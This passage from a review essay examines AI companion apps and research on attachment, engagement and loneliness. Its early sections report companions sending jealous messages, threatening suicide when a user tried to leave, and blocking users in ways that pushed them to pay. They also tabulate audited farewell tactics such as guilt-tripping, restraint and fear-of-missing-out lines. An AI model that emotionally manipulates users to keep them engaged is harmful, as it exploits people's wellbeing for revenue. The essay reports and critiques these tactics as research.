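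Users also had to work at managing their companions' jealousy. One woman's companion objected to her human boyfriend, so she began describing him as her best friend. While she was visiting him, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a real person. A third user's AI boyfriend angrily blocked her after arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more, so her effort to repair the relationship directly produced revenue.

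Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which serve the product instead of the user by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The paywall fits this definition well, but a jealous message is harder to classify because it could have several sources. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that models may also pick up possessiveness from their training data, which probably contains plenty of jealous posts and dramatic fiction. A company that never designed its companion to be jealous could still profit from the jealousy, and could decide whether to remove it.

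The interviews show users reassuring the AI, explaining themselves to it and trying to win it back, but they do not show that this effort made users fonder of it. Several found the AI's jealousy unpleasant, and one woman whose companion threatened suicide was afraid to try another AI relationship. An AI's demands for care can make users put in more effort at first but feel less attached later.

### When the user tries to leave

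A goodbye is a convenient moment to study because the user has just stated what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by measuring how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. They found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets and in more than half of the longest ones, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

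The team then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

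These differences suggest that companions built from language models do not have to be manipulative, but they do not show whether anyone intended the manipulation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters for each conversation, so some of the lines may reflect how a creator wrote the character. The paper does not settle whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the variety of tactics surprised the team.

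To measure the effect of these lines, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines results from the audit and this experiment.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye |
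|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | The chatbot has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | The chatbot demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on talking | 3% | not tested | not tested |
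| Ordinary goodbye | The chatbot wishes the user a calm day | – | 0.23 | 16 |

All five lines kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages, but that figure looks large mainly because almost nobody wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective line kept people in the app about 80 seconds longer.

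Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained some of the extra messages for every tactic. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. Some comforted Jessie, and one person told it that it was about to stop existing.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out line worked no better after a 15-minute conversation than after a 5-minute one. At least one tactic can therefore succeed without a relationship. But 15 minutes is too short to show whether a relationship would strengthen the tactic, and the result may not apply to tactics that rely on motives other than curiosity, which should depend least on a relationship.

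These results also complicate the argument that an AI that seems needy keeps users by making them want to look after it. De Freitas later cited the farewell study as direct evidence for this idea. But the needy line kept people for the shortest time of the five, and guilt did not explain the effect of any of them. At most, the data support a small effect of needy farewells on strangers, apparently for reasons other than guilt. Guilt may matter much more to someone like Orion's user, who has spent months reassuring her AI partner. In the original paper, guilt was expected to be weak in a single short chat for this reason, but nobody has yet run the experiment on people who are already attached.

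Needy lines also made people say they were more likely to quit the app. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The score was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy line and 74 after the restraining one. The fear-of-missing-out line, the tactic that held people longest, scored 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A company that watched only its engagement figures and complaints would therefore have little reason to drop it. An updated summary of the research, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they think the app is trying to manipulate them.

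## Design features or user effort: what the comparisons show

In the simple model of the loop, design features and user effort multiply, so there is no loop if either is zero. It therefore doesn't make sense to ask which of the two matters more.

Researchers can ask how much a change in design or user effort affects attachment, but the answer depends on which apps and users they compare. Suppose that attachment equals an app's design score multiplied by weekly hours of use. Two apps score 2 and 3, and a casual user spends one hour a week on an app while a devoted user spends five. Switching to the better app adds 1 point of attachment for the casual user and 5 for the devoted one. Increasing use from one hour to five adds 8 points on the worse app and 12 on the better one. Effort looks more powerful here only because the two users differ more than the two apps do. If the apps scored 1 and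 10, design would look more powerful. If everyone used the same app, every difference in attachment would seem to come from the users.

The same feature can also affect one person differently over time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a theoretical account of how people respond to chatbots, points out that distress at a chatbot's absence means something different after 18 interactions than after 800. The Kirk trial provides a hint of this, since the AI's level of warmth affected who chose to say goodbye after a month of conversations but not after a single one.

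### Creating an avatar and being imitated

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested a small amount of user effort alongside a feature meant to tailor replies to the user. In the study, 162 American adults talked for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. Some saw no avatar, some picked one of seven ready-made animals, and some described an avatar, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw. The avatar was only a picture, so creating it could not improve the replies.

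The researchers also varied how the chatbot wrote. For half the participants, it kept to a friendly, moderately formal style. For the other half, software set the style of each reply by analysing small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages. People who match each other's language in this way tend to get on better.

People who had created an avatar reported more rapport than those who had picked a ready-made animal (3.96 compared with 3.53 on a five-point scale). Brandt and Wang attribute the difference to the act of creating. However, neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar, whose average evidently fell between the two. The ready-made animals may therefore have lowered rapport, rather than creation raising it. People who had picked an animal were also more likely to talk about the AI system itself, which does not bring people closer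 to a companion.

Participants found the chatbot with the fixed style more satisfying, personal and humanlike than the one that imitated their language. They even rated it as better at adapting to them, at 4.14 compared with 3.74. In the chat logs, the two versions matched users' language about equally on average, but the match declined over the conversation with the fixed style and held steadier with imitation. Brandt and Wang suspect that shifting style from one reply to the next made the character seem incoherent, but they did not test this directly.

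Creating an avatar did not significantly change the effect of imitation, though it might have if user effort and design features strengthen each other's effects. But this was a weak test, with only about 27 people in each of the six groups. Imitation also made the chatbot less appealing, so there was no benefit for effort to increase. None of the differences in the seven main outcomes would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

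The experiment complicates the step in Pang's loop where replies come to fit the user, because people may not feel that a close imitation of their style suits them. Someone who rewrites a persona prompt also knows why the character has changed, whereas Kagami's users had no explanation for its shifts in style.

Effort may also change how people react when a feature fails. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its mistakes. If this holds for companions, users who built their own character would forgive a memory lapse more readily than users who did not.

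### Tailoring with and without authorship

A larger experiment separated tailoring from authorship, although it used apps for changing habits rather than companions. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Everyone answered three open questions about what motivated them and what mattered in their lives. Claude then wrote apps for 240 of them, each designed for the person's goal. Half of these apps drew on the person's answers and half did not. Within each half, only some people could request revisions, up to a limit of three. The remaining 60 people received a fixed app.

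The table shows how strongly people with a generated app felt that it was theirs, on a five-point scale.

| | No revisions allowed | Up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| App ignored the person's answers | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| App used the person's answers | 3.49 | 3.16 |

People felt the most ownership of the app when it was tailored to them and they could not revise it. The option to revise had no effect on ownership of an untailored app, and may have slightly reduced ownership of a tailored one. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people's sense of ownership depends more on recognising themselves in an app than on working on it.

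The evidence for this is fairly weak. The comparisons in the table were exploratory, and the generated apps did no better than the fixed one on any of the outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an earlier study of AI-written text, by Draxler and colleagues, that found the opposite. In that study, more influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership, but personalisation alone did not.

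Each revision request also made Claude rebuild the whole app without seeing the existing version, so a revision could remove parts the person liked. Ownership averaged 3.49 among people who asked for one revision and 2.57 among those who asked for three, but people who disliked their first app probably asked for more changes. The IKEA effect depends on finishing the job, so a revision that goes wrong is a poor test of it. Companion users, by contrast, can usually correct a single reply and keep the rest of the character.

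The tailored apps also depended on user effort. Everyone had written about their lives, but the software passed the answers to Claude for only half the people with generated apps. With the same effort and no revisions, ownership was 0.61 points higher when the app used what the person had written. This fits the idea that features and effort multiply each other's effects better than the idea that features matter more. But Ahmed and colleagues had no group that skipped the questions, so they could not measure what the writing contributed. A comparable test of companions would have people confide in two chatbots, only one of which could draw on earlier conversations.

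### What users bring to a generic chatbot

People may also bring attachment from one chatbot to another. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, researchers recruited 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI and had them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, with a short prompt telling it to act as an AI companion and listen, and had access to each person's earlier sessions. After every chat, participants rated the chatbot on the same 22 scales they had used for their own companion.

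The table shows how many points higher people rated their own companion on five of these scales, which run from 1 to 7.

| Scale | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Depth of what they disclosed | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Distress if they could not use it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

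On many scales, people initially rated the generic chatbot much like their own companion. The gap widened in the second week, perhaps as they noticed the differences, then began to narrow in the third week on 16 of the 22 scales. On every scale, people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the generic chatbot.

Nobody had designed a character for this chatbot or spent months confiding in it, so the similar ratings suggest that users bring much of the relationship themselves, including their expectations and their habits of confiding. After four weeks, people still found their own companion harder to replace than the chatbot and expected to be more upset without it. These feelings probably depend more on a shared history, which four weekly chats could not provide. Because the gap in relationship intensity had started to shrink, the researchers count that scale among the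 16 that converged, but the gap was still 0.81 points in the last week.

Dropout may have exaggerated the convergence. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and people who were less engaged with the chatbot were more likely to drop out. Some people also give high ratings to almost anything, which would make their two sets of ratings similar.

The generic chatbot also had important features, such as fluent answers, a record of earlier sessions and constant patience. The study therefore suggests that experienced companion users can respond strongly to a chatbot with little special design, but not that they could do so without these basic features. People who had never used a companion might have responded quite differently.

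### Is the technology "agnostic"?

Pang and colleagues give users an even larger role. They call the technology behind their AI Amplifier Effect "agnostic" about which emotional course it intensifies. They argue that because the same system healed some people and isolated others, the user must have determined the outcome.

Their sample cannot support this conclusion. Everyone they interviewed was in an ongoing relationship with an AI, so every product had features good enough to sustain one. When all the products in a sample work well enough, the remaining differences tend to look like differences between users.

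The participants also used different systems. The woman who modelled her chatbot on a violent former boyfriend, and later described herself as confident and calmer at work, used Doubao. A woman who said she had become more selfish, and whose therapist advised her not to rely too much on AI, used Replika and Xingye. Outcomes also varied among Doubao users, since another had come to seek validation from the AI instead of from friends. But the two Doubao users' chatbots had different characters and instructions.

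Some relationships changed because a company altered the product. One woman was distressed when her platform removed voice notes, and said it was as if her partner's vocal cords had been cut. After an update changed her partner's voice and memory, another woman described grieving for him while he was still in front of her. *The User-In-Context Framework* argues that platform changes may sometimes explain a user's distress better than the relationship does.

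Randomised trials provide stronger evidence. The warmer versions in the Kirk trial made people more attached, so design features contribute to attachment beyond what users bring.

Companions can also make demands that users never asked for. One man in Pang's study felt guilty because his AI partner went quiet when he mentioned going out with female friends, and sent a message expressing hope that he would not forget her. Pang and colleagues argue that such friction stays within limits the user has set or allowed. But allowing a jealous message is different from asking for one, especially if the user did not expect it.

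Pang and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it concerns the direction of the effect and not its strength. Design features might determine how attached people become, while people's circumstances and habits determine whether the attachment helps or harms them. The Kirk trial is compatible with this, because warmth clearly increased attachment but barely changed average wellbeing. Benefits for some people may have cancelled out harm to others, although warmth may also have had little effect on anyone's wellbeing. Pang and colleagues could add that participants had little power to reshape the AI, so the trial was bound to understate what users contribute.

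Researchers could test this version of the claim by recruiting some people who are recovering from a difficult period and others who are withdrawing from friends, then randomly giving each person a warmer or colder companion. If features only strengthen a change that is already under way, the warmer companion should help the first group and harm the second. If it helped both groups or harmed both, the technology would also be influencing the direction of the change.

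Such a trial would have to record each person's emotional course in advance. Pang and colleagues inferred it from interviews in which people already knew how things had turned out, and in hindsight almost any outcome can look like the continuation of an earlier tendency. For example, one woman often apologised to an AI partner that demanded commitments from her, and felt she was losing her sense of agency. Pang and colleagues interpret this as amplification of her existing tendency to comply, but the AI's demands may have made her more compliant than she would otherwise have been.

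### Who is responsible

Critics of AI companions argue that companies exploit lonely people. Muldoon and Parke make this accusation in the subtitle of *Cruel Companionship*, "How AI Companions Exploit Loneliness and Commodify Intimacy". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that they documented platforms using glamorised language and hypersexualised avatars to make chatbots more attractive.

Companies also seek out users. One of Pang's participants said advertisements popped up everywhere when she read novels online or used social media. Companies can also test different versions of a product to see which one keeps people talking, while users see only the version they are given. On this view, someone who works hard on a companion may be doing what the product encourages, so the user's effort does not excuse the company.

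This argument is especially strong for children. Pang and colleagues recount that a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and that his family sued the company in October 2024.

Other researchers stress that adults choose these relationships and often value them. Pang and colleagues point out that their participants knew they were talking to language models, and object to treating people as patients because they find comfort in AI partners. One participant said she could turn her AI partner on or off whenever she liked, and another felt that hers had strengthened her agency. Many of the people Skjuve and colleagues surveyed likewise associated customising an AI with autonomy and ownership. If companies removed every feature that encourages attachment, these users would lose something they had chosen and worked on.

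But users can feel in control without being in control. The chatbot Orion once produced a message saying that the autonomy had always been his, because his user could not truly leave him. Someone who is very attached may find it hard to turn a chatbot off, although the message is not evidence that this user was trapped.

To support a charge of exploitation, the critics also need to show more than that a feature increases attachment. People may want a warmer companion for good reasons, just as they may prefer a warm doctor. Further evidence could be, for example, that a company kept a feature after learning that it harmed users, or aimed it at the people least able to resist it.

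A company can still be responsible for problematic chatbot use when users contribute to it. Shen and colleagues describe research that links this use to design features such as notifications and agreeable replies, and also to users' low self-esteem and anxiety about attachment. If a company knows that some of its users are vulnerable, it has a reason to take more care. When two causes are both necessary, each party can bear substantial responsibility, and their shares do not have to add up to 100%.

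Asking what each party could have changed may be more useful. Adult users can decide how much time to spend with a companion and what to write in its persona prompt. Only the company can change the hidden instructions, the notifications or the model for everyone. Pang and colleagues call the technology agnostic, but they accept part of this argument, since they hold that platforms that let people form bonds have a duty not to break them capriciously. The critics would also hold the company responsible for how it encourages those bonds.

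## What happens to heavy users over months

Most of the trials described so far lasted a month or less, which is too short to show the long-term effects of habitually confiding in a chatbot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who already used Character.AI, and 439 of them answered a second survey about 12 months later. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. All of them had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters, and half had used it for over a year. The first survey therefore missed the beginning of most people's use, along with anyone who had tried the app and quickly lost interest.

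Both surveys measured three kinds of engagement. Companionship use meant using the characters for company, and self-disclosure meant feeling comfortable telling them personal things. Intensity combined the time a person spent chatting each day, the number of chatbots they would discuss private matters with, and their agreement with five statements, including that chatbots were part of their daily routine and that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. The last statement comes close to describing separation distress, so the intensity score reflects attachment as well as use.

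At the start of the study, participants' average reported daily use fell between the "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes" options. A heavy user here is someone who scores higher than other Character.AI users, not necessarily someone who chats for hours.

### Heavy users tend to stay heavy users

The table shows how well engagement at the start predicted engagement a year later. A dash marks a link that was not statistically significant.

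| At the start | Intensity a year later | Companionship use a year later | Self-disclosure a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Companionship use | 0.40 | 0.49 | – |
| Self-disclosure | – | – | 0.14 |

The 0.43 means that two people who were one standard deviation apart in intensity at the start, but alike on the other measures, would differ by 0.43 standard deviations on average a year later. The row for companionship use compares people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots with everyone else.

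Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of engagement reinforce one another. People who used chatbots intensively went on to use them more for company and to disclose more to them, whatever their original reason for using them. Each standard deviation increase in intensity nearly doubled the odds that a person was still using chatbots at the second survey.

The link from companionship use to later intensity is less certain. It appeared when people picked their main reason from a list, but when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, the coefficient dropped from 0.40 to 0.03 and was no longer significant.

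In the full sample, early disclosure predicted neither how intensively people later used chatbots nor how much they used them for companionship. This does not fit well with the idea that confiding in a chatbot brings people back to it more and more. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots at the second survey (108 had stopped), those who disclosed more at the start rated companionship as a bigger part of their use a year later (0.17), but they still did not use chatbots more intensively.

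These coefficients show persistence rather than growth. If some people are consistently keener on chatbots than others, they will score higher on all three measures in both surveys. Early intensity will then predict later disclosure even if neither affects the other.

The simple model of the loop suggests that lasting differences between people matter more here than effort carrying over from week to week. With a weekly gain of 0.9, one extra hour of effort this week adds only about 15 seconds a year later. For carry-over alone to preserve 43% of a difference for a year, the gain would have to be about 0.984, and a person with a base effort of one hour would then settle at roughly 62 hours a week. The lasting differences could include differences in the gain itself. The result therefore fits a loop, but it would fit a stable habit about as well.

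The typical participant's use did not escalate either. Average scores on all seven parts of the intensity scale were lower in the second survey, although some of the drop is because lighter users were more likely to return. But the number of people who described their chatbots in terms of companionship grew from 173 to 217 of the 331 who continued. Most of them meant a supportive companion. The share whose description was romantic barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%.

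### A small link with lower wellbeing

The researchers measured wellbeing with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support, each on a seven-point scale. They then divided the link between early intensity and later wellbeing into two parts. The indirect part runs through later intensity:

early intensity → later intensity (0.42) → later wellbeing (−0.08)

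Multiplying the two (0.42 × −0.08) gives about −0.03, so a person who started one standard deviation higher in intensity would end up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route. Based on the spread of people's answers, that is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. Wellbeing at the start predicted wellbeing a year later far better, with a coefficient of 0.75.

The indirect links were −0.02 for both self-disclosure and companionship use as people described it. For companionship use as people rated it themselves, the link was −0.01 and not significant. None of the four links would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four times. Among the 331 people who continued, the links were larger, at −0.06 for both intensity and self-disclosure, and the link for intensity would remain significant after such a correction.

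The direct effect is any effect of early use that does not depend on later use. For intensity, it was −0.03 and not significant, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.06, which is too wide to rule out a direct effect as large as the indirect one. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests that past heavy use matters mainly for people who are still heavy users, and that those who have since stopped are no worse off for it.

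Social displacement happens when time or interest that would have gone to other people goes to the AI instead. To look for it, Zhang and colleagues asked people in the second survey how much time they had spent with others in person during the past week. People who scored one standard deviation higher in intensity reported 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives an indirect association between intensity and wellbeing, through in-person time, of about −0.02.

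Lower in-person contact seems to play only a modest role in why heavier users report lower wellbeing, although the researchers conclude that it is the main reason. In their figures, contact explains a little under 30% of the link between later intensity and wellbeing, and about the same share of the links for companionship use and disclosure. After they took contact into account, a link of −0.06 remained between later intensity and wellbeing, which was not significant but was more than twice as large as the part that contact explained.

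### Why the survey cannot settle the cause

The second survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who became depressed a few months before it might go out less, see fewer people and spend more evenings with a chatbot. Their answers would fit the displacement account even though the depression came first. The first survey had no question about in-person contact, so the researchers cannot tell whether anyone's contact fell.

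They also did not report whether people who started with low wellbeing went on to use chatbots more, which would have been a natural test of the opposite direction.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the timing mattered by constructing artificial scores for use at points between the two surveys. Each was a weighted mix of a person's two real scores, with some random noise. Higher scores were linked to lower wellbeing at every point, but the link weakened as the mix moved towards the first survey. Harm from recent use would produce this pattern, but so would people turning to chatbots when they were unhappy. The artificial scores also add no information about how much people actually used chatbots between the surveys.

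Dropout is another difficulty, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them could not be reached, because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific. Roughly nine in ten of those still active responded. Dropout was also not random, since the odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in wellbeing.

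So heavy users who felt well were the most likely to be missing, and their absence could make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers controlled for starting wellbeing and applied a standard correction for each person's estimated chance of returning. Neither step can account for reasons for leaving that they did not measure.

The same pattern makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, a year later, but the first figure includes the 743 people who never came back, and they were happier on average than those who did.

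### Companionship and disclosure in a single survey

Many of the same researchers also wrote *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, which reports the one-off survey of 1,131 Character.AI users mentioned earlier. The survey had the same entry requirements as the year-long study, and the proportions of men, women and long-term users matched to within a percentage point. The two samples probably overlap a great deal, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

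In this survey, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.27. Part of the reason may be that the intensity scale includes an item about being proud to tell others about one's chatbot use. People who are confident and have sympathetic friends may find that item easier to agree with.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (−0.48), and the gap was wider among intensive users. This is because wellbeing rose with intensity among the other users, with a coefficient of 0.30. The coefficient for companionship users was 0.31 lower, or about −0.01, so heavy companionship users had about the same wellbeing as light ones.

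Among companionship users, wellbeing fell by about 0.30 for each standard deviation increase in disclosure, while among other users it rose slightly. The decline is surprising because confiding in other people usually goes with better wellbeing. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) suggests that chatbots cannot confide in return and may respond badly to emotionally charged conversations.

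Another possible explanation is that low wellbeing leads to disclosure rather than resulting from it, since people who are suffering have more distressing things to confide. A language model sorted conversations donated by 237 participants. Among those in which people revealed the most, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. The year-long survey also gives this explanation some support, since disclosure at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later.

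The findings about intensity and disclosure are also based on a small group. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. When the researchers classified people by their own descriptions instead, 51% counted as companionship users. This larger group still had lower wellbeing than other users, but the gap no longer widened significantly with either intensity or disclosure.

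In a survey of chatbot users, seeking emotional support from chatbots was associated with greater loneliness among people with few offline friends. Stanford reports that these users felt lonelier afterwards, but the survey cannot show this because it did not record how lonely they were beforehand. The paper itself acknowledges that unhappy people may seek out companionship from chatbots.

### Loneliness and chatbot use, every four months

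Folk and Dunn's year-long study is better suited to studying which changes come first, because they surveyed people four times instead of twice. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2,149 participants had an average age of 40 and that half lived in the United Kingdom. The surveys were four months apart, and 979 people completed all four.

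In each survey, the researchers asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes since the previous one. Between 26% and 30% had done so at least once. Because social purposes included asking for advice on a life decision, many of these people would not regard a chatbot as a companion.

With their two measures of loneliness, the single question about emotional isolation and the broader measure of social connection, they could test four links.

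| | Did it predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict a worse score four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Low social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so she would not expect a chatbot to change it much within months. Her explanation is reasonable, but a single question is also a less reliable measure than a longer scale. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* recommends caution because its analyses were exploratory.

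If both links for emotional isolation are real, they form a loop in which isolation leads to chatbot use, which leads to more isolation. Unlike the loop that Pang and colleagues describe, this one doesn't require users to grow fonder of the AI or work on its character. The two loops could also operate together, for instance if a lonely person puts more effort into a companion and then sees less of their friends. But the average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly during the year, so any loop had evidently levelled off for most people, or was too weak to notice.

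The researchers also asked about major events, such as moving house or a breakup. People felt less connected four months after a breakup, but they did not use chatbots more. Sudden losses therefore do not seem to be the usual reason people turn to chatbots, though a slower decline in someone's health or friendships could still increase both their chatbot use and their isolation.

### What randomised trials add

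*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, discuss impersonal topics or talk about whatever they liked.

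The differences between randomly assigned groups were modest and mixed. People assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, more likely to use it in problematic ways and less social with other people. But this time was not randomly assigned, as participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. People who were already struggling may have talked for longer, just as they may have on Character.AI. The finding that voice loses its advantage with heavy use has part of the same problem, because the researchers assigned voice at random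 but users chose how much to use it.

Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, she pointed out that the researchers had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no comparison group without one. The trial therefore provides some evidence about which kind of chatbot is better, but not about whether people would have been better off without one.

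Three other trials included people who did not talk to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran the 21-day trial that compared a companion with word games. Chatting had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But some participants, especially those who saw the chatbot as more human, reported that it had affected how they got on with family and friends.

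In the second trial, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student chosen at random, or writing in a journal. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* describes the study as preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to their plan beforehand. Loneliness fell most among students who texted a person, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests that supporting someone in return helps people feel that they matter, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to do this. This explanation is hard to reconcile with users who spend their evenings reassuring an AI partner, unless caring for a chatbot doesn't produce the same feeling.

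De Freitas notes that the students had briefly met their human partner face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Both could have favoured the human partner. The chatbot did seem to ease negative mood. According to UBC, the researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful.

The remaining trial had the most favourable result. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without the app. This companion had a therapeutic purpose, so the result may not generalise well to romantic characters on Character.AI.

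None of the three trials found that chatbots made people lonelier on average, and the Kirk trial found almost no difference in wellbeing between warm and cold versions after a month. These results are reassuring about moderate use over a few weeks. Heavier use could have different effects, because people who chat for hours a day for a year may not have much time left for friends.

### How relief and decline can both be true

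Results for chatbots are better in experiments that measure loneliness right after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much it would help. The conversations seem to have helped mainly because people felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot kept up the conversation.

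The team then had people use a companion daily for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session, but according to De Freitas, these benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next.

This also explains an apparent conflict between findings on journaling. De Freitas reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did, while the students in the two-week trial did equally well with either. De Freitas compared how people felt just after using the companion. The student trial measured whether daily use had changed their loneliness over two weeks, and any temporary relief could easily have worn off by then.

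An AI companion could relieve a user's loneliness each evening while the user grows lonelier over months. Suppose, using invented numbers, that loneliness runs from 0 to 100 and a man begins most evenings at 50. An hour with his companion brings him down to 40 until the next morning. But he used to spend that hour phoning friends, and as those friendships fade, his starting level rises by a quarter of a point a week. After 40 weeks he begins at 60, and the companion brings him down to 50.

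Suppose a heavy user feels ten points less lonely after a chat, in the fortieth week as in the first, but becomes ten points lonelier over the 40 weeks. A researcher who tested him only before and after a chat would find the relief and miss the long-term increase. The user might well credit the companion with getting him through a bad year, since he feels better every time he uses it and never sees what his evenings would have been like without it. The relief also gives him a reason to return, and he needs it more as he gets lonelier.

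*When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection?* (Folk, 2025) calls AI companions "social junk food" that satisfies people for now but displaces more lasting fulfilment. Dunn compares them to potato chips. She told the Association for Psychological Science that she sees nothing terrible in turning to a chatbot when deprived of company, as long as it does not replace better forms of contact. Both comparisons assume that people have something better available. If the man in the example had no friends to phone and would otherwise have watched television, the companion would give him the same relief without replacing any human contact.

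Heavy users could also feel relief in the short run and have poor wellbeing in the long run without companions doing any lasting harm. People with poor wellbeing may be more likely to use companions heavily, just as people in pain are more likely to take painkillers.

### Selection, reverse causation or displacement

Three main explanations are offered for why people who rely on chatbots for company tend to be lonelier. One is selection, in which people who are already isolated are more likely to become companion users. Another is reverse causation, in which people use chatbots more after their wellbeing falls. The third is displacement, in which chatbot use reduces people's time with others or interest in them, which lowers the users' wellbeing.

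Selection certainly happens, though its size is uncertain. In the one-off survey of Character.AI users, the link between smaller social networks and companionship use was slight (−0.03), though people with smaller networks also disclosed more to chatbots (−0.10). Network size was strongly related to wellbeing (about 0.5). The wellbeing gap between companionship users and others was −0.22 in models that accounted for network size and −0.48 in models that didn't, but the models also differed in other ways, so network size may not explain the whole reduction. The smaller gap also doesn't prove selection, because using a companion may have shrunk people's networks.

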